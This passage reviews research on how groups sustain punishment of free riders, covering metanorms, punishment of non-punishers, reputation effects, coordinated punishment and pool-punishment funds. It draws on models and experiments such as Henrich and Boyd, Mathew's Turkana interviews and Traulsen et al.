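The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson gave one answer in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their model, people who follow a "moralistic" strategy cooperate, punish those who don't, and punish those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough and nearly everyone follows this strategy, nobody gains by dropping any part of it. Fudenberg and Maskin's threats against reluctant punishers work in a similar way.

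Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, accept that an endless series of threats to punish non-punishers is logically sound, but they say it "seems like a mathematical trick" and question whether people really punish someone for failing to punish a non-punisher. In their own model, the series can stop after a few steps if people have at least a slight tendency to copy the majority.

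The N members of a group first decide whether to contribute. They can then punish non-contributors, then those who didn't punish, and so on up to a last stage. Each member has a separate habit for each stage. Members mainly copy the habits of people who earn more, but they also give some weight, α, to whatever habit is most common. Anyone who intends to contribute or punish forgets to do so with a small probability e.

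Suppose that almost everyone contributes and punishes. Someone who stops contributing saves the full cost in every round. Someone who stops punishing saves much less, because there is nobody to punish unless a member slips up. Punishing non-punishers is rarer still, since one member must forget to contribute and another must then forget to punish. Each further stage multiplies the saving by roughly N × e. If punishing costs φ and takes ρ from the target, members keep punishing at stage i, the last one, if α is greater than about

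(e × φ/ρ) × (N × e)^(i−1).

Take a group of four in which contributing costs a member 12 tokens, punishing costs 2 and removes 6, and members forget 5 percent of the time. The approximate values are:

| Last habit in the series | What a member saves by dropping it, per round | Weight on conformity needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing, with no punishment | 11.4 tokens | More than 50% |
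| Punishing non-contributors | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| Punishing those who do not punish non-contributors | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Punishing those who spare these non-punishers | 0.016 | 0.07% |

Conformity alone could sustain contributions only if people gave more weight to copying the majority than to copying the successful, and then no new habit could spread, however useful. But a very weak tendency to conform is enough to keep people punishing at the last stage. Members then punish at the earlier stages out of self-interest, because anyone who fails to punish at one stage is punished at the next. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) relies on a related asymmetry. A member gives up the same amount by contributing however many others contribute, but loses very little by punishing once free riders are rare.

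Rare violations therefore have opposite effects in the two models. Axelrod's agents copy only success, so nothing restores their vengefulness once it stops affecting their payoffs. In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity is most effective when violations are rare, because punishing then barely lowers an agent's payoff and everyone else does it. Which model is more accurate depends on whether people copy punishment simply because it is common. Some evidence suggests that they do, since Kamei and colleagues also thought that conformity best explained how third parties punished in Newcastle and Sonipat.

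However, the saving shrinks from stage to stage only if N × e is less than 1, meaning the group averages fewer than one error per round. With a 5 percent error rate, this condition fails in groups of 20 or more. Members must also be able to tell who failed to punish whom, which gets harder with each stage.

The model also doesn't explain how punishment begins. A group in which nobody contributes or punishes is just as stable, and conformity helps keep it that way. Henrich and Boyd suggest that cooperative groups earn more and that members of other groups imitate them, but this requires at least one group to have become cooperative already.

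### Do people punish non-punishers?

In several experiments, people have not followed the metanorm. Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay (2008) let players in a cooperative game reward and punish one another. The players neither punished those who had spared free riders nor rewarded those who had punished free riders. They were more willing to support players who had rewarded cooperators.

Many subjects who have the chance to punish members for not punishing a rule-breaker punish the enforcers instead. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, cites Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006), among others, for this finding.

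In other experiments, participants do punish non-punishers, but mainly those who observed the violation rather than those who were its victims. Martin, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *When do we punish people who don’t?*, compared the two using games for money and stories about everyday situations. Participants consistently punished observers who let a violator off. They punished victims less for the same failure, and sometimes not at all.

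The clearest evidence of a duty to punish comes from Mathew's interviews with Turkana adults. On cattle raids, each warrior has about a 1 percent chance of dying, so the group has a strong interest in discouraging cowardice. Mathew told 70 people about an imaginary warrior who sees another man act cowardly and either punishes him or does nothing. Another 60 people heard about warriors who punished a coward too harshly or punished an innocent man. Everyone answered seven questions, including whether the warrior had done wrong, whether they would criticise or punish him, and whether they would refuse to help him.

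The respondents disapproved of the warrior who did nothing far more often than of the one who punished appropriately. They disapproved even more of those who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. The statistical tests treat each person's seven answers as separate observations, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But the gap between punishing and doing nothing was large, and 59 people who heard a similar story about adultery answered similarly.

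The Turkana also restrict who may punish. Respondents were more likely to condemn a man for punishing a coward if he had not consulted others or did not belong to the group responsible for the punishment. In another set of stories, 38 people judged a warrior who took revenge on his punisher. They disapproved of the revenge more when the warrior had deserved his punishment.

These answers suggest a simpler way to stop the regress than Henrich and Boyd's. If people regard sparing a coward as just another violation, they can respond to it with the same criticism, beatings and refusals of help, and they don't need a separate rule for every level. Mathew makes this argument, but also reports that nobody described a case in which the group had punished someone for failing to punish. The interviews therefore show only what people think should happen to a man who shirks this duty. Failures to punish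 may be rare or hard to detect, or milder reactions, such as a loss of respect, may be enough to prevent them.

### Why the findings differ

A victim who does not punish may be forgiving the offender, which many people would say is up to the victim, whereas an observer who does nothing leaves a wrong against someone else unpunished. This difference may explain part of the disagreement among the experiments, because every contributor in a public goods game is a victim of the free rider. Players who see another contributor decline to punish may think he is entitled to forgive his own loss. If so, public goods games are poorly suited to studying the punishment of non-punishers.

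But the same distinction cannot explain the Turkana answers, since a coward endangers every man on the raid, including the one who lets him off. The Turkana differ in that particular people have the duty to punish. A deserter's age-mates know that they are supposed to punish him, much as a boss knows that she is supposed to discipline her employees. In most laboratory groups, nobody has more of a duty to punish than anyone else. Strimling and Eriksson's surveys suggest that, among equals, rules that restrain punishers are stronger than rules that require people to punish.

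Inaction is also hard to interpret, because a player who assigned no punishment points may not have been free riding. A player who did punish leaves no such doubt, and anyone who resents the punishment knows whom to target. In Mathew's stories, by contrast, respondents know that the warrior saw the cowardice.

The range of possible responses matters too. A laboratory player usually has to pay to take money from a non-punisher, which is a drastic response to a mild failure. The Turkana respondents could say they would merely criticise him or refuse to let him marry into the family. They were also answering hypothetical questions, and promising punishment is easier than carrying it out. But Martin and colleagues' games with real money show that hypothetical questions are not the whole explanation.

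Mathew suggests that informal duties to punish may have weakened in societies with police and courts, which discourage people from punishing one another. This is plausible, but the Turkana differ from university students in many other ways. One could test the idea by asking the same questions in several herding societies with courts and several without.

### Enforcing a harmful rule

None of these mechanisms requires the rule to be good. In Axelrod's game, the thresholds of 0.018 and 0.012 would be the same if defecting harmed nobody. In Henrich and Boyd's model, contributors and non-contributors share the benefit of contributions equally, so its size doesn't matter when members compare what the two groups earn. Boyd and Richerson make the point in their title with the words "or Anything Else". If enough people punish those who break a rule and those who tolerate it, they can sustain any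 behaviour, even one that leaves everyone worse off.

Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a rule that brings their group no benefit. They had 232 students in Melbourne play a public goods game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, a student received 30 tokens and could contribute up to 20. Each contributed token returned 0.25 or 0.2 tokens to every member, compared with 0.4 in Fehr and Gächter's game. At 0.25 the group breaks even, and at 0.2 it gets back only 0.8 tokens for each one contributed.

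Half of the groups could punish, at the usual rate of three for one. Their members contributed several times as much as those in the other groups:

| Return to each member per token | Group's gain or loss per token | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Among the students who could punish, 72 percent did so at least once, and most of the punishment came from high contributors and fell on low ones. At the lower return, the extra contributions cost each member an average of 10.8 tokens over the 20 rounds, small compared with the 600 tokens each received. Punishment cost each member more, about 39 tokens over the first 19 rounds, counting both what punishers spent and what their targets lost. Groups assigned an average of 39 points in those rounds, but the median was only 12, so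 a few very punitive groups account for much of the punishment.

In a second experiment, 115 people read the rules of the game with a return of 0.2 and rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. They earned $10 for matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing zero as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group. Some participants first saw how a real group with punishment had played, and those who saw more punishment tended to condemn contributing zero more strongly. Punishment may therefore strengthen the belief that the punished behaviour is wrong.

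The rule the students enforced was not arbitrary, though. Even at a return of 0.2, each contribution gives something to the other three members, so someone who contributes nothing still gains at the contributors' expense. Abbink and colleagues think that the students were applying familiar ideas of fairness or generosity without considering whether the group as a whole gained. Students would probably be less willing to enforce a rule that required throwing tokens away. Because they could not see who had punished whom, they also could not punish non-punishers. The experiment shows that ordinary peer punishment can sustain a mildly harmful rule, but the claim that a metanorm can sustain any rule still rests on theory.

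If that theory is right, a metanorm makes a harmful rule harder to abandon. The others can't tell a member who stops punishing because she thinks the rule does no good from one who wants to save tokens, so they punish both. Henrich and Boyd expect imitation of richer groups to replace harmful rules eventually, but this doesn't help a group that has no richer neighbours to copy. The Turkana requirement to consult others before punishing may offer some protection, because it gives members a chance to object before anyone has a duty to act.

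## Reputation, and punishing only when others do

Under a metanorm, members punish rule-breakers because they may be punished themselves if they don't. Other people can also influence the decision without threats. If they trust a member more after seeing her punish a rule-breaker, that trust may make up for what she lost by punishing. If they join in, punishing may become safer or feel more reasonable. When neither happens, even a member who is willing to punish may do nothing.

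### Why people may trust a punisher

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that punishing can show good character much as a peacock's tail shows good genes. In their model, a chooser decides whether to accept someone as a partner. Some candidates are trustworthy, meaning that they benefit more from cooperating than from cheating when others trust them, while the rest do better by cheating. The chooser can't see which kind a candidate is, but does see whether they accepted a loss to punish someone for being selfish to a third person.

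The chooser can infer from punishment that someone is trustworthy only if trustworthy people tend to lose less overall by punishing. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why they might. Someone who benefits from lasting relationships, and so has a reason to be trustworthy, also gains more if a grateful victim or a leader rewards her for punishing. Trustworthy people also attract more partners, who can protect them from revenge.

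Suppose half of the candidates are trustworthy, and the chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 to a cheat. A chooser who accepts a candidate at random then loses 0.5 on average. In one of the paper's simulations, a trustworthy candidate is four times as likely as a cheat to lose little enough from punishing to make it worthwhile, so suppose 40 percent of trustworthy candidates and 10 percent of cheats punish. Then 80 percent of punishers are trustworthy, and the chooser gains 0.4 on average by accepting one. Only 40 percent of non-punishers are trustworthy, and the chooser loses 0.8 on average by accepting one. The chooser should therefore accept only punishers, which gives candidates a selfish reason to punish.

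The reason to punish can disappear if the chooser also sees who helps others. Suppose helping is worthwhile for 80 percent of trustworthy candidates and 10 percent of cheats. A candidate who punished but did not help then has only a 47 percent chance of being trustworthy, so the chooser should reject him. One who helped but did not punish has an 84 percent chance, so the chooser should accept her. The chooser can therefore ignore punishment, so nobody gains a partner by punishing.

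Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with about 1,200 pairs of people. Candidates first had a chance to punish a stranger who had refused to share money, to share money themselves, or to do each in turn with different people. They then played a trust game with a chooser who knew what they had done. The chooser sent the candidate some money, the experimenters tripled it, and the candidate decided how much to return.

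| What the candidate could do | Share who did it | Extra money choosers sent them | Extra money they returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only punish | 41% punished | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punish and help | 30% punished | 4 points | No significant difference |
| Only help | 81% helped | 39 points | 25 points |
| Punish and help | 82% helped | 37 points | 22 points |

The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between people who punished or helped and those who did not. Choosers trusted punishers more, and were right to when they had no other information. But when they could also see who helped, punishing increased choosers' trust only a quarter as much, and fewer people punished.

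Fear of punishers explains little of why choosers sent them more money. Jordan and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some pairs played an ultimatum game instead of the trust game. The chooser offers the candidate part of a sum, and if the candidate rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A chooser therefore has reason to offer more to someone vindictive. Choosers offered punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers in this game, compared with 16 in the trust game.

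Strimling and Eriksson's respondents, by contrast, trusted a person who let an offence go more than one who yelled. Yelling may suggest a bad temper in a way that quietly paying to punish does not. Colleagues and flatmates also usually know whether someone is helpful, so they learn less from seeing her punish. If so, punishing improves a person's reputation most among people who know little else about her, and not at all if nobody sees it. Jordan and colleagues add that punishers may act out of outrage, without thinking about their reputation.

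### Refusing to help a violator

Reputation can also work against the rule-breaker. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have behaved well towards others and refuse to help those who have not. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd added indirect reciprocity to a public goods game in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004). Members first decide whether to contribute and later have many chances to help one another. Those who contributed refuse to help anyone who did not.

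In the four-member game, the violator gained 12 tokens by free riding. If helping someone costs 4 tokens and gives the recipient 10, two refusals to help him cost him 20 tokens, which is enough to deter him. Peer punishment would have cost a member 5 tokens, but each refusal saves the refuser 4, so a contributor has no reason to leave refusing to others.

The economic historian Avner Greif describes a similar arrangement among Mediterranean traders in the eleventh century. They relied on one another as agents overseas, and agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. A merchant gave up little by keeping to the agreement, since an agent who had cheated others might cheat him too.

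But a reply in *Nature*, *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* (2005), questions whether the model escapes second-order free riding. Because refusing to help saves tokens, a member could contribute to the pot, accept help from everyone and never give any. She gets away with it if the others excuse every refusal, but if they condemn every refusal, they also condemn a member who rightly turned away a free rider. In the example, that member saves 4 tokens by refusing but may lose help worth 10 later, so she does better to help the free rider if the chance of being misjudged is above 40 percent.

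Observers therefore need to know whom she refused and what that person had done. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa considered 4,096 strategies, each combining a way of judging others with a rule about whom to help. They found eight that keep cooperation stable even when the recipient gains only slightly more than the helper gives up, and all eight distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones. These strategies work badly when members misunderstand each other, because two members who disagree about whether one refusal was justified may go on to disagree about everyone who responds to it. Finding out who deserves help also takes effort, and members can leave that work to others as well.

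### Safety in numbers

A rule-breaker may take revenge on someone who confronts him alone, but he can hardly take revenge on four accusers. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, built this advantage of punishing together into a model. If n members punish together, each loses k/n^a, where k is what a lone punisher would lose. In most of their calculations, a is 2, so four punishers each lose a sixteenth of what one would lose alone, and a quarter as much in total.

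A small example shows how this changes the decision to punish. In the four-member game, let each contributor who joins in take 5 tokens from the free rider. He contributes again in the next round only if he loses more than the 12 tokens he gained, so all three contributors must punish him. If they succeed, each gains 8 tokens from his contribution. A lone punisher would pay 9 tokens, including the expected cost of revenge, so two would pay 2.25 each and three would pay 1 each. The gain or loss for one contributor is:

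| How many of the other two punish | If she punishes | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −9 | 0 |
| One | −2.25 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

It is stable for all three members to punish, because anyone who stopped punishing would give up 7 tokens, and it is also stable for nobody to punish, because anyone who started alone would lose 9. A member here has a reason to punish only when others do, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma she has less reason to punish when others do.

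Which outcome the group reaches depends on what the members expect of each other. If she thinks that each of the others will punish with probability x, independently of the other, punishing gains her on average

7x² − 2.25 × 2x(1 − x) − 9(1 − x)².

This is positive only if x is above 0.6. Three contributors who would all like to punish together will therefore do nothing if each thinks the others are only 50 percent likely to act. None of them is free riding or thinks that punishing is wrong.

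They can reduce the risk by first finding out who is willing to punish. Suppose each can signal her willingness at a cost of 1 token, and they punish only if all three have signalled. A failed attempt then costs her 1 token instead of up to 9, so signalling is worthwhile even if she thinks the chance of the others being willing is only 38 percent. A member who signals and then stays out gains nothing, because the punishment fails without her.

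A contributor can again gain by leaving punishment to others if the group has more willing punishers than it needs. If each punisher removed 7 tokens, two would be enough to deter the free rider, and the third contributor would keep 8 tokens by not punishing, compared with 7 by punishing. The stable outcomes would then be two punishers or none.

### How coordinated punishment could spread

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model has the same two kinds of outcome. Groups of 18 play for 25 rounds on average. In the first round, punishers give up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal too, they contribute and punish anyone who does not. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only what they gave up to signal. In later rounds, they punish if enough others did so the last time someone failed to contribute.

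Strategies that earn more become more common over time. A population with no punishers is stable, because a rare punisher is usually the only one in her group and gives up some of her payoff to send a signal that achieves nothing. A mixture of punishers and non-punishers can also be stable. Punishers do better than non-punishers only in groups with exactly as many punishers as they need, where cooperation would end if one stopped punishing. In groups with more than enough, punishers lower their own payoffs for punishment that would have happened without them. In this model, second-order free riders therefore survive in the mixture but cannot take over, because as punishers become rarer, more groups have just enough of them, and cooperation in those groups depends on each one.

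Some punishers must also be honest about their intentions. A liar could signal an intention to punish, let others do the punishing and enjoy the resulting cooperation. Sending the signal must therefore require a large enough sacrifice that lying brings no net benefit.

Rare punishers can spread only if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles find that slight genetic relatedness within groups, about what they estimate for human foraging groups, is enough if a contribution creates four times what the contributor gives up and each punisher needs no more than three others to join in. Four punishers in a group of 18 can achieve about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

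The model assumes that only free riders face punishment. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) allows free riders to punish contributors too, and reaches the less hopeful conclusion stated in its title. The larger side is better protected, and in a group where few contribute, the punishers are outnumbered.

### Do people prefer to punish together?

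Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019), in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, put 2,004 Americans into groups of three for a single round. Each player either kept 5 units of money or gave 2 to every member, including himself. The experimenters then picked one member as the target and let the other two punish him, at a price of 1 unit for every 3 removed. Each punisher said what she would do without knowing the other's decision, what she would do if the other punished, and what she would do if the other did not. The second and third answers divide the 1,336 punishers as follows:

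| When she punishes | Share of everyone asked | Share of those who ever punish |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.9% | – |
| Only if the other does | 10.0% | 47.5% |
| Whatever the other does | 5.5% | 25.9% |
| Only if the other does not | 5.6% | 26.6% |

The first row understates people's willingness to punish, because almost half of the players had cooperated and their partners had little reason to punish them. Among players who had cooperated and whose target had kept his money, 24 percent punished without knowing what the other partner would do.

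Among those willing to punish, the largest group would do so only if the other person did too. If two such people share a group and each waits for the other to start, the free rider goes unpunished, even though both were willing to join in. About a quarter would punish only if nobody else did, as in the volunteer's dilemma. A second study with 2,316 people gave similar results. In the two studies combined, 43 percent of those who ever punished did so only together with the other person, and 32 percent did so whatever the other person did.

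Neither a lower risk of retaliation nor a lower cost can explain this preference, because the target could not retaliate and punishing cost 1 unit whether or not the other person joined in. Molleman and colleagues asked the participants in the second study about their motives. Compared with others who punished, those who punished only in company agreed slightly more that they did not want to earn less than the other punisher, or to let that person down. They were no more likely to say that they had been unsure what was appropriate. People who punished regardless of what the other person did reported the most anger, which may be why they were willing to punish alone.

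The differences in motives were small, and the participants were explaining choices they had already made. More surprisingly, in a follow-up two weeks later with 381 of the participants, those who cooperated only if their partner did were no more likely than others to punish only if someone else did.

### Copying strangers' punishments

In Molleman's game, a player's decision affected the earnings of the person she was joining, or at least how they compared with her own. *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2021) removed this connection by letting participants adjust their punishment to what 50 earlier players had done, who had no stake in the game. The 999 American participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could spend up to 10 points on punishing a partner who defected, at the usual rate of three for one.

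About half of the participants could respond to how many of the earlier players had cooperated. Of these, 36 percent never punished, and a third of the rest punished defectors more when cooperation was more common. The other participants could respond to how heavily the earlier players had punished defectors, and 46 percent of them never punished. *Conditional punishment* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that the conformists among them spent 0.8 points on average if the earlier players had spent nothing, and 6.5 if the earlier players had spent 10. They often matched the earlier players' average.

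Many other participants spent the same amount whatever the earlier players had done. Among those of them who had cooperated, the most common choice was 8 points, which left them and the defector with equal earnings. Overall, each extra point in the earlier players' average raised punishment by only about 0.16 points, because so many people ignored that average or never punished.

Li and colleagues used a simulation to explore what such habits do over time. Agents cooperate if they believe that more than half of the population punishes defectors. Conditional punishers act if they believe that more than half of the others punish, or that more than half cooperate, depending on their type. If mistakes are very rare and everyone's behaviour is visible, cooperation prevails in the long run when

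I + C/2 > 1/2,

where I is the share of agents who always punish defectors and C is the share who do so conditionally. If 30 percent always punish, more than 40 percent must be conditional punishers.

Conditional punishers who copy punishment can start cooperation where it is rare, because a few chance punishments may lead them all to punish. But they can stop just as suddenly if they happen to see too few others punishing. Those who respond to the level of cooperation are slow to get it started but sustain it once it is common. Cooperation appeared quickly and was stable when the simulated population included both kinds.

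These thresholds of one half are convenient assumptions, and real people probably differ in how many others must punish before they will. If even the most willing member waits to see one other person punish, no one will start, however many would follow. But a member who is willing to punish alone may prompt a second to join her, and the second may prompt a third.

People's beliefs about each other therefore matter as much as what they want. In *Social Influence on Third-Party Punishment*, Carbonara and Fabbri let third parties punish someone who had taken money from a passive player. They then told some of the third parties how much others had spent on punishment on average, and let them decide again. The further this average was from what they had expected, the more likely they were to change their punishment. Some changed it only if they also knew that five other participants would see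 their decision and vote to send them a smiling or a sad face, which did not affect their earnings. A group member who expects her colleagues to disapprove of punishment may therefore leave a violation unpunished, even if they are silent because they expect her to disapprove.

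## Paying a common body to punish

When willing punishers each wait for someone else to begin, the group can use pool punishment, in which members pay into a fund before anyone has broken a rule. An official or a fixed procedure then decides how to use the money.

A member who pays into a fund does so before she knows who will break the rule, or whether anyone will, and she has nothing left to decide once someone does. A peer punisher has to decide what to do about a particular free rider, who may offer her an excuse or take revenge. Anyone who can read the fund's accounts can also see who has paid, even in a year without violations. Under peer punishment, nobody could tell a willing punisher from a second-order free rider in such a year.

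Members can still be second-order free riders, however, by leaving it to the others to finance the fund.

### Yamagishi's experiment

In 1986, Toshio Yamagishi published the first public goods experiment with punishment. Members of four-person groups decided how much to contribute to a shared good. In two of the three versions, they could also pay into a punishment fund, and the group's lowest contributor then lost either the amount in the fund or twice that amount (Van Lange, Rockenbach and Yamagishi, 2014, *Reward and Punishment in Social Dilemmas*).

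| Version | Average share of their money that members contributed to the shared good |
|---|---|
| No fund | 44% |
| Fine equal to the fund | 52% |
| Fine of twice the fund | 74% |

In the four-member game, a free rider gains 12 tokens. The three contributors could cancel that gain by each paying 2 tokens into a fund that deducts two tokens from the free rider for every token it receives. A lone peer punisher, at the usual rate of three tokens deducted for each one spent, would have to spend 4. The fund is less efficient because it takes 6 tokens in total, but each contributor pays only half as much as the lone punisher would.

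Yamagishi's participants paid little into the fund, and Van Lange and his co-authors infer that the threat of a fine was enough. Fining only the lowest contributor can have a large effect for little money, because it gives every member a reason not to contribute the least.

With the larger fine, participants who had little trust in others contributed more to the shared good as the rounds went on, but not with the smaller fine or without a fund. Yamagishi's explanation is that many people who would like everyone to cooperate hold back because they expect others to free ride, and an effective fund removes this fear.

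By the same logic, distrustful people have more reason to pay for the fund, because they expect others to cheat and may think that only fines will work. People who think that others will contribute anyway see little need for fines. In later studies, participants were indeed more likely to pay for sanctions when cooperation was in serious trouble.

National differences fit this account less well. When Yamagishi repeated the experiment with 48 groups of Americans, the main results were the same. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese participants had and contributed more when there was no fund. He had predicted that the two countries would also differ in their payments to the fund, but that difference did not appear.

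In an analysis of many experiments, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) also found that punishment raised contributions more in high-trust societies such as Denmark and China than in low-trust ones such as Greece and Turkey. They suggest that punishers need to feel that others appreciate and support what they do. If so, distrust may make people want sanctions but also make it harder for individuals to impose them, which is a reason to give the job to a common body.

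### Cheap punishment or stable punishment

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model to compare punishment by a common fund with punishment by peers. In the main example, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Each participant can contribute 1 unit, which triples in value and is split equally among the other four. Each gains 2 if all five contribute and 0 if nobody does. People can also stay out and earn 1 on their own.

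A member who supports the fund pays 0.7 units in advance, whether or not anyone breaks the rule. Everyone the fund punishes then loses 0.7 for each member who paid. Suppose that four members contribute and pay. The fifth member's payoff depends on whom the fund punishes:

| What the fifth member does | The fund punishes only free riders | The fund also punishes non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
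| Contributes but does not pay | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Does neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the fund punishes only free riders, contributors gain 0.7 by not paying into it, so fewer and fewer people pay and the fund runs out of money. If it also punishes non-payers, a contributor who tries to save 0.7 loses 2.8.

When everyone contributes, peer punishers spend nothing on punishment, so they earn the full 2 units, the same as contributors who would never punish. Non-punishers can therefore become common by chance and let free riders back in, as in the long runs of Axelrod's norms game. Punishing non-punishers hardly helps, because a group can't identify them when no one breaks the rules.

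Sigmund and his colleagues calculated what the population would look like in the long run if people always copied higher earners and very rarely tried anything else:

| Kind of punishment available | Only free riders face punishment | Those who do not punish or pay also face it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | 14% pay into the fund | Practically everyone pays |
| Peer punishment only | 94% are peer punishers | 94% are peer punishers |
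| Both | 95% are peer punishers | Practically everyone pays into the fund |

The population that pays into the fund is much more stable, but each person earns 1.3 instead of 2.

These results depend on people being free to stay out. If everyone has to take part, free riders take over no matter which kind of punishment is available. If people can stay out, those who do earn more than participants when free riders are common, and so become common themselves. A few contributors can then start cooperating again in a small group, which gives punishers another chance to spread. The model therefore does not apply to a shared problem that nobody can avoid, such as climate change.

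### Which kind of punishment people choose

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model's predictions. In groups of five, each person could stay out of a round and receive 40 cents, or take part and decide whether to contribute 50 cents to a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. Peer punishers paid 50 cents for each person they punished, and that person lost 1 euro. Supporters of the fund, which the instructions called the police, paid 50 cents before seeing the contributions. Each free rider then lost 1 euro for every supporter.

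After some practice, each group played 25 rounds. From the eleventh round, people who contributed but did not punish, or did not support the fund, faced the same penalty as free riders. In the last ten rounds, most members of a group used punishment this often:

| Kind of punishment available | Share of rounds in which most members used it |
|---|---|
| Peer punishment only (6 groups) | 27% |
| Fund only (6 groups) | 83% |
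| Both (8 groups) | 87.5% for the fund, 0% for peer punishment |

The 27 percent figure understates people's willingness to punish, because in many rounds there was nobody to punish. With so few groups, only the preference for the fund when both kinds of punishment were available differed significantly from 50 percent. Contrary to the model's prediction, members used the fund slightly more than peer punishment when they could choose either and only free riders faced punishment.

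Once the fund also punished non-payers, average earnings fell by about a third, to roughly 51 cents a round. Members could earn at most 55 cents if everyone contributed and paid for the fund, compared with 105 cents if everyone contributed and nobody had to pay for it. Traulsen and colleagues point out that members would have done better to abandon the fund for peer punishment. But when the other four all supported the fund, a member who stopped paying saved 50 cents and lost 4 euros, so nobody could gain by leaving alone.

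The size of this loss is weak evidence about real police forces or courts, because Traulsen and his colleagues made the fund costly on purpose, to find out whether people preferred the more stable arrangement or the more profitable one. A fund that needs only one official for a hundred members might cost each of them very little.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

People can also choose between arrangements by moving. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose each round between a public goods game with peer punishment and one without it. Most began in the game without punishment, but after a few rounds they started to move, and in the end everyone chose the game with punishment and contributed almost everything.

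In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) added a fund to this design. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14. In each of 50 rounds, a student could join a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment or a game with a fund, or stay out. The payoffs followed Sigmund's model. If everyone in a game contributed, each gained 2 units, minus the half unit that members of the fund game paid into the fund in advance. In half of the groups, the fund punished only free riders, while in the other half it also punished contributors who had not paid into it.

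| | The fund punishes only free riders | The fund also punishes non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Students choosing the fund game, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Students choosing the fund game, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Students choosing peer punishment, first round | 56% | 55% |
| Students choosing peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
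| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

The students began with much the same preferences in both versions and then learned different things. Those who joined the fund's game paid into the fund in 54 of 1,149 decisions when it punished only free riders, and in 3,155 of 3,174 when it also punished non-payers.

Students apparently reached these outcomes by imitation. They could not talk, had 15 seconds to choose, and saw only how many people had used each strategy and what it had earned. When students changed strategy, they switched to the most profitable one of the previous round about 60 percent of the time. A majority could therefore adopt a fund without anyone proposing or arguing for it.

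Peer punishment lasted better than Zhang and colleagues had expected. In the groups where the fund also punished non-payers, students who chose peer punishment punished in only 9 percent of their decisions, yet this kept free riding in their game down to 16 percent. The few who punished gained 0.78 units a round on average, while contributors who did not punish gained 1.77. Students in the peer punishment game and the fund game earned almost the same on average, because free riding and punishment used up most of what the peer punishment players saved by not paying a fee.

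The experiment left out the main weakness of each arrangement. Nobody could retaliate against a peer punisher or punish a contributor, and nobody could corrupt the fund through bribery or theft. Real groups may have to choose between peer punishment that leads to feuds and a common fund run by corrupt officials.

### Collecting the fee before punishing free riders

Most funds can't afford to punish everyone who deserves it. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, tested whom a fund with limited money should punish first. They used the four-member game and gave each member 9 extra tokens, which they could pay into the fund. Under one rule, the fund took everything from whoever had contributed least in the game, then turned to the next lowest contributor, until its money ran out. Another rule worked the same way but started with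 whoever had paid least into the fund. Two further rules combined these, one in each order.

When each token in the fund removed one token from a target, the groups behaved as follows:

| Whom the fund punished | Payments to the fund | Contributions to the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Low contributors only | Low | Low |
| Low contributors first, then low payers | Low | Low |
| Low payers only | High | Low |
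| Low payers first, then low contributors | High | High |

The group created the fund to deal with free riders, but punishing them first may leave nothing for punishing contributors who don't pay into the fund. Suppose one member free rides, two contributors pay 9 tokens each into the fund, and the third contributor pays nothing. The free rider has at least 44 tokens, so punishing him uses up all 18 tokens in the fund, and the third contributor keeps her 9 tokens without penalty. If the others follow her example, the fund soon can't punish anyone.

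Paying is safer when the fund punishes non-payers first. Suppose four members each have 1 token, and the fund punishes only those who keep theirs, dividing the loss equally among them. If the other three pay, a member who keeps her token loses 3. If nobody else pays, she loses nothing by keeping it. She therefore does best to pay when the others do, like people who punish only when others do. But here the most she can lose by going first is 1 token, and nobody can punish her for paying.

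The order did not matter in a second experiment, in which each token in the fund removed three tokens from the person punished. The fund had enough money to punish both kinds of free rider, and almost all groups contributed fully under either combined rule. Punishing low contributors alone still did not work. The advice to collect the fee first therefore applies mainly to groups with too little money to punish both kinds.

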